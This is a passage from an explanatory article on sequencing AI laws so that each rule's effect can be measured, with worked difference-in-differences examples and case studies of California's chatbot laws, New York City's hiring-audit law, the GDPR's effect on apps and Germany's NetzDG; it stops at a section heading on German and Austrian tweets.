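# Sequencing AI regulations so the effects of earlier rules can be measured first

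## What it means to measure one AI rule before adding the next

Sequencing artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means adopting or applying rules in a chosen order. Its advocates usually want lawmakers to move slowly enough to measure the effect of one rule before they add another. The idea is older than AI, but it gained support in the mid-2020s, when legislatures began to pass AI laws faster than researchers could study them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law.

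California's first law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI program that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which is broad enough to cover some general-purpose assistants. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine wherever a reasonable user might think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also send a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

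Six months later, on 1 July 2026, the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up a second, much longer bill. SB 1119 proposed risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and daily time limits for children. TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that there was "no empirical record" by which to judge the first law, and spoke of a "sequencing problem". Its letter appears in the committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 1119* (2026).

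TechNet was right about the record. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators do not start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until 1 July 2027. Each yearly report gives the number of times the operator referred a user to crisis services in the preceding calendar year, describes the operator's protocols, and may contain nothing else. The first count will therefore cover 2026, when the law already applied, and there will be no official count for 2025 to compare it with. The reports will also omit the number of users, so nobody can calculate a referral rate from them. A rise in referrals from one year to the next could come from better detection, a larger audience or more people in distress. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the law does not require them to report the results.

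The legislature passed the second bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it replaces SB 243's provisions for minors and that most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The first reports under SB 243 are due the same day. By then the old provisions for minors will have run for eighteen months at most.

TechNet had asked for harmonisation, not delay. It complained that operators would face two notification standards and two crisis protocols for the same conversation. Replacing the old provisions for minors addressed part of that complaint, but it also shortened the period in which anyone could observe them working. A second law was already planned before SB 243 applied. When Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, he promised to build on SB 243 with a new bill the following year.

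### Four ways of waiting

An ex post evaluation is a study of what a law changed, done after the law applies. It normally needs a baseline, meaning measurements of the outcome from before the law applied. SB 243 provides for reports, but not for an ex post evaluation or a baseline.

Lawmakers who say they want to wait for the evidence may have any of four courses in mind:

- They pass no new law until they have seen what the earlier one did.
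- They pass the new law but postpone the date on which its duties begin.
- They pass the new law with an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it.
- They try the new rule on a small scale, with a few firms or in one place, before extending it.

The choice affects both the people the new rule would protect and what anyone learns. If lawmakers pass nothing or postpone the start, researchers can observe the earlier rule largely undisturbed for a while. A law with an expiry date protects people at once and sets a date by which lawmakers have to review the results, but it makes the earlier rule's effects harder to measure. Only a small trial provides evidence about the new rule before it applies to most people. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call an expiry date a "sunset clause" and a start date that depends on a condition, such as an agency having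 the expertise to enforce the law, a "sunrise clause".

People who want to wait before regulating AI also disagree about which evidence should come first. Some want proof of harm. Newsom took this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced models, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Others want technical standards. In *Science, Standards, Laws*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Dean Ball pointed out that courts can hold a carmaker responsible for failed brakes because detailed federal standards define what working brakes do. He thought nobody yet knew enough to write such standards for AI models, so he wanted scientific research first, then standards, then laws. Both groups want to know more about AI before legislating, whereas sequencing, as TechNet used the word, means learning about the effects of a law.

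### The laws in place at the end of 2026

Most of the AI laws that such an evaluation might study are very young, and some have not started.

- European Union: the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with bans on certain uses since 2 February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which it had first set for 2 August 2026.
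- United States, federal: there is no general AI statute. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove them on request.
- California: SB 53, on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced ("frontier") models, has applied since 1 January 2026, like SB 243. SB 1119 follows in 2027.
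- New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, also on frontier models, on 19 December 2025, and it starts on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois: the state had enacted its own frontier law by October 2026, when John Bailey compared the three states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- Colorado: legislators passed an AI Act against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and have put off its start more than once. AI Law Tracker, a compliance site, gave the date as 1 January 2027 when it listed the law in July 2026.
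- China: interim measures on generative AI services have applied since 15 August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content since 1 September 2025.
- South Korea: the AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes New York's RAISE Act as closely following California's SB 53. Hochul signed the New York law thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, so New York borrowed a design that no company had yet had to comply with.

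### The argument for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier, both legal scholars, argue that legislators who hurry usually get the details wrong and that the errors last. A statute is hard to undo because of inertia, because companies reorganise around it, and because a compliance industry grows up with an interest in keeping it. They cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals through American homes before anyone understood the harm to health. They see the same fault in bills that single out the largest AI models by the computing power used to train them, because many more models than the drafters intended will soon cross any fixed threshold. They go further than sequencing and conclude that the best course is often to pass nothing and leave AI's harms to the courts.

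The narrower case for measuring one rule before adding the next rests on six premises.

1. Someone can measure the effect of the earlier rule.
2. The answer arrives before lawmakers have to decide on the next rule.
3. The answer bears on the next rule and could change the decision.
4. Adding the next rule now would spoil the measurement.
5. The harm that people suffer during the wait is smaller than the gain from knowing more.
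6. A mistaken law is hard to remove, so lawmakers cannot safely pass it now and repeal it later.

Waiting to pass the next rule teaches lawmakers nothing useful if the earlier rule can't be measured, or if the result comes too late or doesn't bear on the next rule. If the next rule covers different firms and different harms, lawmakers can pass it without disturbing the measurement, so they don't need to delay it for that reason. Because rules are hard to repeal, lawmakers can't count on acting now and correcting themselves once the results are in.

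The chatbot case meets only some of these conditions. SB 1119 rewrites the rules that an evaluation of SB 243 would have to study, so it would spoil the measurement. But legislators could learn very little from a tally of crisis referrals, published in the second half of 2027, about whether audits or time limits protect children. They could not look to another state for evidence either. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators to document a comprehensive assessment of risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

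The same legislative session offers mixed evidence on how hard it is to repeal a rule. Lawmakers replaced SB 243's provisions for minors less than a year after Newsom signed them. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they also repealed the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which protected children's data online. In both cases a stricter law replaced the old one, so neither shows that a legislature will withdraw a rule that turns out to be useless. SB 690 did loosen the law, by removing individuals' right to sue under one part of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act.

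### The argument against waiting

The opposing argument is that people continue to be harmed while researchers measure a rule's effects, and that waiting may not produce the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. A high standard of proof for new rules then helps companies keep secret the evidence needed to meet it. They recommend starting with rules that bring out information.

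The version of SB 1119 before the committee would have supported some of this measurement by having the state attorney general publish yearly findings on the audits and give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. That is much more than SB 243 will provide. SB 53 is also meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. The report describes a system in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims.

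On the harm done during a wait, the committee's analysis lists eight cases since November 2023 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to a young person's suicide or self-harm, or to violence against others. It also cites a finding that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 11% of them daily. These figures explain why legislators felt unable to wait, but they do not help anyone judge SB 243, because seven of the eight cases happened before it took effect and the eighth happened in Canada. The hearing had evidence that the harm is serious, but none that the existing law had failed to stop it.

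### Collingridge's dilemma

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and daily habits, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to a British royal commission in the 1900s, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes became apparent, towns and industries had grown up around the car.

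The dilemma doesn't clearly favor either side of the debate. A legislature that waits learns more but loses some of its power to act on what it learns. With companion chatbots, that loss could come quickly, because half of teenagers already use them and companies are building businesses on that use. Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had chosen wrongly.

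That advice applies to laws as much as to machines, because laws also become hard to change. When Dickinson and Frazier complain about laws that outlive their reasons, they make the same point about laws that Collingridge made about technology. Expiry dates, delayed start dates and small trials are all meant to keep a law easy to reverse, but they help only if someone can tell, within the time allowed, what the law has changed.

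## How a law's effect is measured, and how a second law obscures it

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened once it applied and what would have happened without it. An evaluator can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it, and most of the work of an ex post evaluation goes into making that estimate believable.

Suppose a country passes rule A, which requires social media platforms to remove harmful posts within a day of a complaint. The evaluator first chooses an outcome to measure. The share of all posts that are harmful is a better outcome than the number of posts removed, because it is what the legislature wanted to reduce. Platforms can easily supply the number of removals, but it also rises when users post more abuse or when moderators delete lawful posts as a precaution. To estimate the share, the evaluator has reviewers judge a random sample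 of posts against a fixed definition and calculates the number of harmful posts per 10,000.

The next step is to measure a baseline, the share of posts that are harmful, at least once before the rule applies. Several measurements are better because they show whether the share was already falling. The definition of a harmful post and the sampling method have to stay the same afterwards, or the later figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

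The evaluator then checks whether platforms complied. If they ignored rule A, an unchanged share of harmful posts is evidence of weak enforcement, not evidence about whether takedown deadlines work. If only some platforms complied, the overall change understates the rule's effect on those that did. For example, if platforms carrying half of all posts comply and the overall share of harmful posts falls by 4 per 10,000, the share on the complying platforms fell by 8 per 10,000, provided it did not change on the others. Both numbers are useful to legislators, since 4 is what the rule achieved as enforced and 8 is roughly what full enforcement might achieve.

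### Comparing the change in two countries

A fall in harmful posts after rule A may have nothing to do with rule A. Users may have moved to private groups, or an ugly election campaign may have ended. The evaluator therefore looks for a comparison group, meaning people, firms or places that the law does not reach, and measures the same outcome there at the same times. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change where the law applies:

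effect = (L₂ − L₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

L is the outcome where the law applies, and C is the outcome in the comparison group. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the measurements before and after the law takes effect. In the made-up figures below, the country with rule A later adds rule B, while a neighbouring country has neither.

| Harmful posts per 10,000 | Before | After rule A | After rule B is added |
|---|---|---|---|
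| Country with the rules | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| Comparison country | 40 | 36 | 35 |

The estimated effect of rule A is (38 − 50) − (36 − 40), which is −8. A before-and-after comparison in the country with the rule would have given −12, wrongly including a fall of 4 that also happened in the neighboring country. Comparing the two countries only after the rule, at 38 and 36, would have made the rule look ineffective or harmful.

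The subtraction depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the law, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both countries. They can start at different levels, but the country with rule A must have been on course to go from 50 to 46 without it. Nobody can verify this directly, and it often fails in politics because legislatures tend to act just after a scandal, when the problem is at a peak and about to subside anyway. The result also depends on whether the change is measured as an amount or a percentage. The comparison country's fall from 40 to 36 is 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall from 50 gives 45, which shrinks the effect of rule A from −8 to −7.

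The last step is to check whether the estimate could be due to chance or to an earlier trend. Reviewers who read 10,000 posts will not find exactly 50 harmful ones each time, and the estimate combines four such counts. With 10,000 posts in each sample, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 13 per 10,000, enough to hide an effect of 8. With 100,000 posts in each sample it moves the estimate by about 4, and with a million by a little over 1. To check for an earlier trend, the evaluator runs the same calculation on older figures, as if rule A had begun a year earlier. The result should be close to zero. A large result means that the two countries were already drifting apart before the rule.

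### What rule B adds, and what it hides

Rule B requires platforms to suspend accounts that repeatedly post harmful material. Once it applies, the estimated effect of the two rules together is (30 − 50) − (35 − 40), or −15. The estimate for rule A alone was −8, so the estimate has changed by −7 since rule B began.

That extra −7 could be the effect of rule B. It could equally be a delayed effect of rule A, if the moderators whom platforms hired to meet the takedown deadline needed a year to become good at the job. The two rules may also interact. Platforms need the record of offences created by takedowns under rule A to spot repeat offenders under rule B, so rule B might have a large effect alongside rule A but little effect on its own.

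The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but data from two more countries could. Suppose both started at 50 and, like the first country, would have drifted down to 45 with no rules. One has only rule A and ends at 37, and the other has only rule B and ends at 42. Rule A's effect is then −8 and rule B's is −3, which add up to −11, and the remaining −4 in the first country comes from having both. If the country with only rule A had ended at 32 instead, rule A's effect would have grown to −13 by itself, and rule B would have added only −2.

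If both rules had started on the same day, the evaluator would have seen one figure fall from 50 to 30 and another from 40 to 35, and could have reported only the combined effect of −15, not the −8 for rule A alone. This is the statistical case for sequencing, but it has two limits. Spacing the rules out helps only if the earlier rule's effect has settled by the time the later one begins. Several successive estimates of −8 would make a late surge from rule A hard to believe, but the table has only one. Waiting also cannot separate rule B's own effect from its interaction with rule A, because the country never has rule B without rule A.

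How much this matters depends on what the legislature is deciding. To judge whether the package works, it needs only the combined effect, −15. If it wants to drop the costlier rule, or to copy one of the rules for another industry, it needs to know the effect of each.

### Rules that spread, and firms that move early

Large platforms often prefer a single moderation policy, so they may apply rule A in the comparison country too, which is then no longer free of the rule. Suppose its fall from 40 to 36 came entirely from platforms extending rule A there. Without the rule, its share would have stayed at 40 and, assuming parallel trends, the other country's would have stayed at 50. The true effect is then −12, but the formula still gives −8. If the rule worked equally well in both countries, the formula would give zero. Displacement causes the opposite error. When people who post abuse move to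 accounts or services in the comparison country, harmful posts rise there, and the evaluator overstates the rule's effect at home by counting that rise as part of it.

Firms also prepare before a law applies. Suppose the share of harmful posts was 54 when parliament passed rule A, and platforms had cut it to 50 by the start date a year later, while the comparison country stayed at 40. An evaluator who uses the start date as the baseline estimates an effect of −8, while one who uses the day of the vote estimates −12. Anticipation can also have the opposite effect, if firms rush to do as much as possible of what will soon be illegal. The longer the gap between passing a law and applying it, the earlier the baseline has to be, and often nobody collected data before the law was expected.

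### Harms too rare to count

Everything so far assumes an outcome that happens often. But laws on frontier AI models, such as California's SB 53, deal largely with disasters that may not have happened yet.

Suppose a disaster occurs on average once in 20 years, and a rule halves that rate to once in 40. If disasters strike independently and at a steady rate, the probability of ten disaster-free years is e^(−10/20), or 0.61, without the rule and e^(−10/40), or 0.78, with it. Ten disaster-free years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the rule works as they are if it does nothing. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that to 56 per cent. It would take about 92 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the rule by ten to one.

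Even a disaster would be only weak evidence that the rule has failed, because the probability of at least one in ten years is 0.39 without the rule and 0.22 with it. Data from more countries would help if each had its own record of disasters, but when failures cross borders, the whole world has only one. Regulators can instead count near misses, which are more frequent, but these indicate the rule's effect on disasters only to the extent that the two have the same causes. For the rarest disasters, nobody has the data to confirm that they do.

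### Policy accumulation

Real legislatures rarely stop at two rules. *Neglected challenges to evidence-based policy-making* (Adam, Steinebach and Knill, 2018) argues that policy accumulation is making it harder to learn which policies work, even for those who want to. Policy accumulation occurs when governments add rules faster than they remove them, which increases the number of policy targets and instruments. Many of the instruments depend on one another, and governments change them in an uncontrolled way, so evaluators cannot relate a change in the outcome to any one component. The paper presents accumulation as an additional source of what evaluation researchers call the attribution problem, the difficulty of saying which of several causes produced a change.

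Goltings (2026), in *When Policies Pile Up*, reports that Christoph Knill's research group found social and environmental policies accumulating in all 25 countries it studied. The accumulation was worst where the officials who write policies work apart from those who carry them out. In Italy and France, rules tend to grow faster than the administration can implement them, while Scandinavian countries usually match rules to administrative capacity well. An overstretched administration also complicates measurement, because a new law can weaken an older one by taking up its inspectors' time. An evaluator who sees the older law's effect fade might then wrongly conclude that the law itself had stopped working.

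Adam and his co-authors look to better evaluation for a remedy. One option is to use more sophisticated methods, which can separate the effects of policies in a crowded mix. But the findings are more detailed and conditional, so they carry less weight with politicians. A later chapter by Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *The Threat to Evidence-Based Policy Making*, recommends using such methods to estimate the conditional effects of single policy elements, meaning how well each works given the others around it, instead of one average effect. Conventional methods are poorly suited to this, and the results are hard to interpret and communicate.

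In the four imaginary countries, rule B removes 3 harmful posts per 10,000 where there is no rule A and 7 where there is, so an evaluator asked whether rule B works would have to give both figures. A minister can still use that answer. But while two rules allow only four combinations, five allow 32 and ten allow 1,024. The United States has 50 states and the European Union 27 members, so most combinations of ten rules would not exist in any of them. The evaluator would have to assume that most interactions between the rules are zero, and the results would depend heavily on that assumption.

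Sequencing addresses only part of the problem that Adam and his co-authors describe. It would replace uncontrolled reform with planned dates, giving evaluators a clean before-and-after comparison for each new rule. But the number of rules would still grow, and some would still depend on one another.

### New York City's hiring law, where compliance was in doubt

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score or sort candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50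 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American employment regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

Four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

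An evaluator cannot turn 14 out of 267 into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The law applies to a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which the city's rules define by the weight the employer gives to the tool's output. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. As a result, outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a condition Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Of the 26 firms that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped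 using such tools for jobs in New York, which may count as an effect of the law but produces no audit.

The published audits can't substitute for the missing outcome either. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two areas. If employers with bad results don't publish them, the published ratios will look good whether or not hiring has become fairer.

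In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, although by one industry count more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is not a measure of evasion. A more lasting problem for evaluation was that the city kept no public repository, and some employers overwrote each audit by posting the next at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to archive copies themselves. Without such copies, nobody could compare a tool's ratios in 2024 with those in 2023.

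The city's own checks were little help. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. A lack of complaints therefore did not show that employers were obeying the law.

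An evaluation of Local Law 144 fails at an early step because there is no baseline from before July 2023 and no reliable measure of discrimination since. If hiring in the city turned out to be no fairer, the reason could be that audits don't work or that few employers carried them out. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination or increasing it.

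The chance to find out is also shrinking. The Comptroller's findings led the department to promise stronger enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency that has become more aggressive across its work, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. A jump in enforcement complicates evaluation much as a rule B would, even though the text of the law is unchanged. Possible comparison groups are disappearing too. Illinois employers could have served as one until 1 January 2026, when the state began to require notices about AI in employment decisions and to prohibit its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is preparing a wider strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

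### The GDPR and app stores, where the outcome could be counted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and puts duties on firms that process it. To study its effect on mobile apps, economists could use an outcome anyone can count, the number of apps entering and leaving a store. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked these changes quarterly for 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

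Google publishes no catalogue of apps, so the researchers built one by following its suggestions of similar apps. They saw only 44 per cent of apps in the quarter of their launch, so a raw count would have understated recent launches. They corrected for this by comparing each quarter's new apps at the same age.

About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until the autumn of 2017, and 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps fell by almost a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent after the law began. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the GDPR. Using an economic model, they estimate that in the long run the loss of new apps would reduce the value consumers get from the market by about a third.

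Janßen and colleagues had no untreated comparison group, as they acknowledge, because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer lives, and most apps sell worldwide. Within a year, 42.1 per cent of EU-made apps had left, compared with 37.7 to 50 per cent of apps made in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. A difference-in-differences calculation using these figures would give an effect near zero. Janßen and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the GDPR reached everyone, which is the case of rule A spreading to the comparison country. The same figures would also appear if something other than the GDPR had removed apps all over the world.

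Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute the drop in apps to Google's first large clear-out of outdated and low-quality apps, which they say began at about the same time as the GDPR, after Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017. Their daily counts show that Google's store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 alone, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. The number of apps kept falling until the end of April, held steady for a month, and began to fall again a few days before the GDPR applied. In quarterly data, these episodes appear as one spike. Apple's App Store, which serves Europeans under the same law, shrank far less.

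Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and dismissed them as too early or too late to explain the spike, but they did not discuss the December 2017 requirements. Some of their supporting evidence would also be expected if Google's policies were the cause. They found that the departing apps had received few updates, and took this to mean that their developers would not pay for compliance, but a purge of outdated apps would remove the same ones. Their best evidence on departures is that 29.7 per cent of apps that asked for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of the others. Either the GDPR or a purge by Google of apps without privacy policies would produce that gap.

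The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because launches also dropped by about half in Apple's store. The GDPR applies there too, so Apple is not an untreated group, but a cause confined to Google cannot explain a change in both stores. However, launches began to fall before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues expected this, because a developer who knows in 2017 that costs will soon rise has less reason to start. Their 47 per cent figure compares the period after the law took effect with all the earlier quarters, including those in which launches were already falling. The figure therefore understates the law's effect if developers were anticipating it. If the market was cooling for some other reason, both the figure and the estimate of what consumers lost attribute part of that decline to the law.

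The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. The third of all apps that disappeared accounted for only 3.3 per cent of usage on average, so counting apps makes the loss look much larger than it would have been for users. Nor does the number of apps measure privacy, which the GDPR was meant to protect. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, was 6.5 percentage points lower after the law, but it had already been falling. When the researchers allowed for that earlier decline, the difference shrank to 2.3 points.

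A rule with a clear boundary is much easier to study. Reinhold Kesler, one of the team, also examined App Tracking Transparency, Apple's rule restricting how apps track people across other companies' apps. Google did not impose the rule, so apps in the Google Play Store could be the comparison group. In July 2026 he published an expanded version of the study, with evidence from the rule's first four years. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, he found that the rule made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, although many people had expected developers to switch from advertising to payments.

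## What Germany's NetzDG showed about measuring a content moderation law

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to make social media platforms remove illegal posts quickly. It followed a surge of online abuse against refugees, more than a million of whom had arrived in 2015 and 2016. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that NetzDG required large platforms to act on posts that fell under any of 22 offences already in the criminal code, such as defamation and incitement to hatred, and created no new offences.

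NetzDG covered commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. From 1 January 2018, a platform had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and it normally had seven days to decide harder cases. It did not have to look for illegal posts itself. A platform could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on them every six months, and the government promised to evaluate the law within three years.

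A test from before the law provided a rough baseline. In 2016 and early 2017, Jugendschutz.net, a youth protection body, reported about 200 illegal posts to each of three platforms. Facebook removed 39 per cent, YouTube 90 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent, according to *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, used these results to justify the law. But the test measured how platforms treated posts reported by an accredited organisation, not how much illegal material ordinary users saw.

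The platforms also changed before the deadlines applied. In tests for a voluntary EU code on hate speech, their average removal rate in Germany rose from 52 per cent in December 2016 to 100 per cent the following year, though on only about 200 posts. An evaluator who used the later figure as a baseline could not have found any improvement from the law, and one who used the earlier figure would have had to separate the effect of the coming law from that of the code.

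### Why the platforms' reports could not be compared

In the first half of 2018, Twitter counted 264,818 NetzDG complaints and Facebook counted 886, although Facebook had more users. Heldt traced the gap to the complaint forms. Twitter and YouTube had added a NetzDG option to the menu for reporting a post. Facebook had put a separate form behind a link near its legal notice, and the form warned users that a false statement could be punishable. Complaints made with Facebook's ordinary report button were not counted under NetzDG. Echikson and Knodt calculated that Facebook's 65 or so NetzDG reviewers each had fewer than five posts a month to review.

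Removals were also hard to interpret. Heldt found that all three platforms checked a reported post against their own community guidelines first and considered German law only if the post passed, so a post that broke both counted as a guideline removal. The platforms removed a post worldwide if it broke their guidelines, but blocked it in Germany if it broke only German law.

The law did not require platforms to separate the two kinds, but YouTube did so from the start. *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* contains the platforms' figures, which Germany's federal government compiled in April 2021 in answer to questions from the opposition Free Democrats.

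| Half-year | Facebook: complaints | Twitter: complaints | YouTube: posts removed | YouTube: removed under German law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, first | 886 | 264,818 | 58,297 | 16,176 (27.7%) |
| 2018, second | 500 | 256,462 | 54,644 | 12,922 (23.6%) |
| 2019, first | 674 | 496,346 | 71,168 | 12,449 (17.5%) |
| 2019, second | 3,087 | 843,527 | 71,907 | 3,751 (5.2%) |
| 2020, first | 4,292 | 765,715 | 90,814 | 3,466 (3.8%) |
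| 2020, second | 4,211 | 811,469 | 73,477 | 1,865 (2.5%) |

YouTube's removals under German law fell by 88 per cent in these three years, while its removals overall rose by a quarter. If YouTube had widened its guidelines to cover more of what German law forbids, the law would have had a large effect even though removals under it fell. But reviewers may have started recording the same decisions under a different category, or users may have posted less content that was illegal but allowed by the guidelines. The government said it could not compare the guidelines with the criminal code, because platforms kept changing both the guidelines and how they interpreted them.

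The reports also left out posts that software removed before anyone complained. Users can't complain about a post that has already been removed, so a platform would receive fewer complaints if it improved its filters, as it would if it hid its complaint form.

Fines were no better as a measure, because the fines against Facebook and Telegram were not for leaving illegal posts online. Facebook paid €5 million over a faulty report. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the messaging service Telegram was fined €5.125 million for lacking a complaint channel and a legal representative in Germany.

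### Two verdicts on overblocking

Critics of NetzDG mainly feared overblocking, in which a platform removes lawful content to avoid a penalty. The law punished platforms for systematically leaving illegal posts up but not for taking lawful ones down. On the day the deadlines began, Twitter blocked a post in which Beatrix von Storch, a politician from the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), abused Muslim men. It later suspended the account of Titanic, a satirical magazine that had mocked her post. Twitter based the suspension on its own rules, so a count of removals under German law would have missed it.

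For the official evaluation, the justice ministry commissioned an expert opinion from Martin Eifert, a law professor, due on 31 January 2020. By then the body that monitored the platforms' complaint procedures had produced only one report for him to use. In its own evaluation report, adopted on 9 September, the federal government found that platforms handled complaints much better than before, and it saw no sign of overblocking (Bundesregierung, 2020). Its main evidence was that platforms had rejected most complaints, so they could not have been deleting whatever users reported.

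That reasoning shows that platforms did not simply delete whatever users complained about, but they may still have wrongly removed some posts. Twitter rejected 89 per cent of complaints in the first half of 2018 and still acted on 28,645. If one in ten of those posts had been lawful, Twitter would have removed nearly 2,900 lawful posts in six months, and its rejection rate would have been the same. Eifert himself said that systematic overblocking was mere speculation without a comprehensive review of the content. The government acknowledged in its report that it lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions.

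Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion on overblocking in their uncommissioned study, *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*. They drew up criteria for overblocking, applied them to the available data and found signs of it. They also concluded that the law had no significant direct effect, because platforms removed far more content under their own rules, often automatically, than under German law alone.

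The two sides disagreed largely about how to define overblocking. The government replied that removing a post that is lawful under NetzDG is not automatically overblocking, because other laws and the platform's own rules may legitimately forbid it. German courts had already split on whether Facebook could delete lawful posts. In August 2018, a higher court in Dresden allowed it to delete hate speech that broke no German law, while one in Munich ruled that it could not delete lawful posts.

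Even with an agreed definition, an evaluator would have to show that NetzDG caused the removals. If platforms acted mostly on their own rules and the law changed little, as Liesching and colleagues argue, they might have removed the same lawful posts without it. But the law could still have caused removals if fear of fines led platforms to tighten those rules, which Heldt considered possible. The Free Democrats asked why the government had not commissioned an empirical study of overblocking and whether it planned one, but received no direct answer to either question.

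### Comparing German and Austrian tweets

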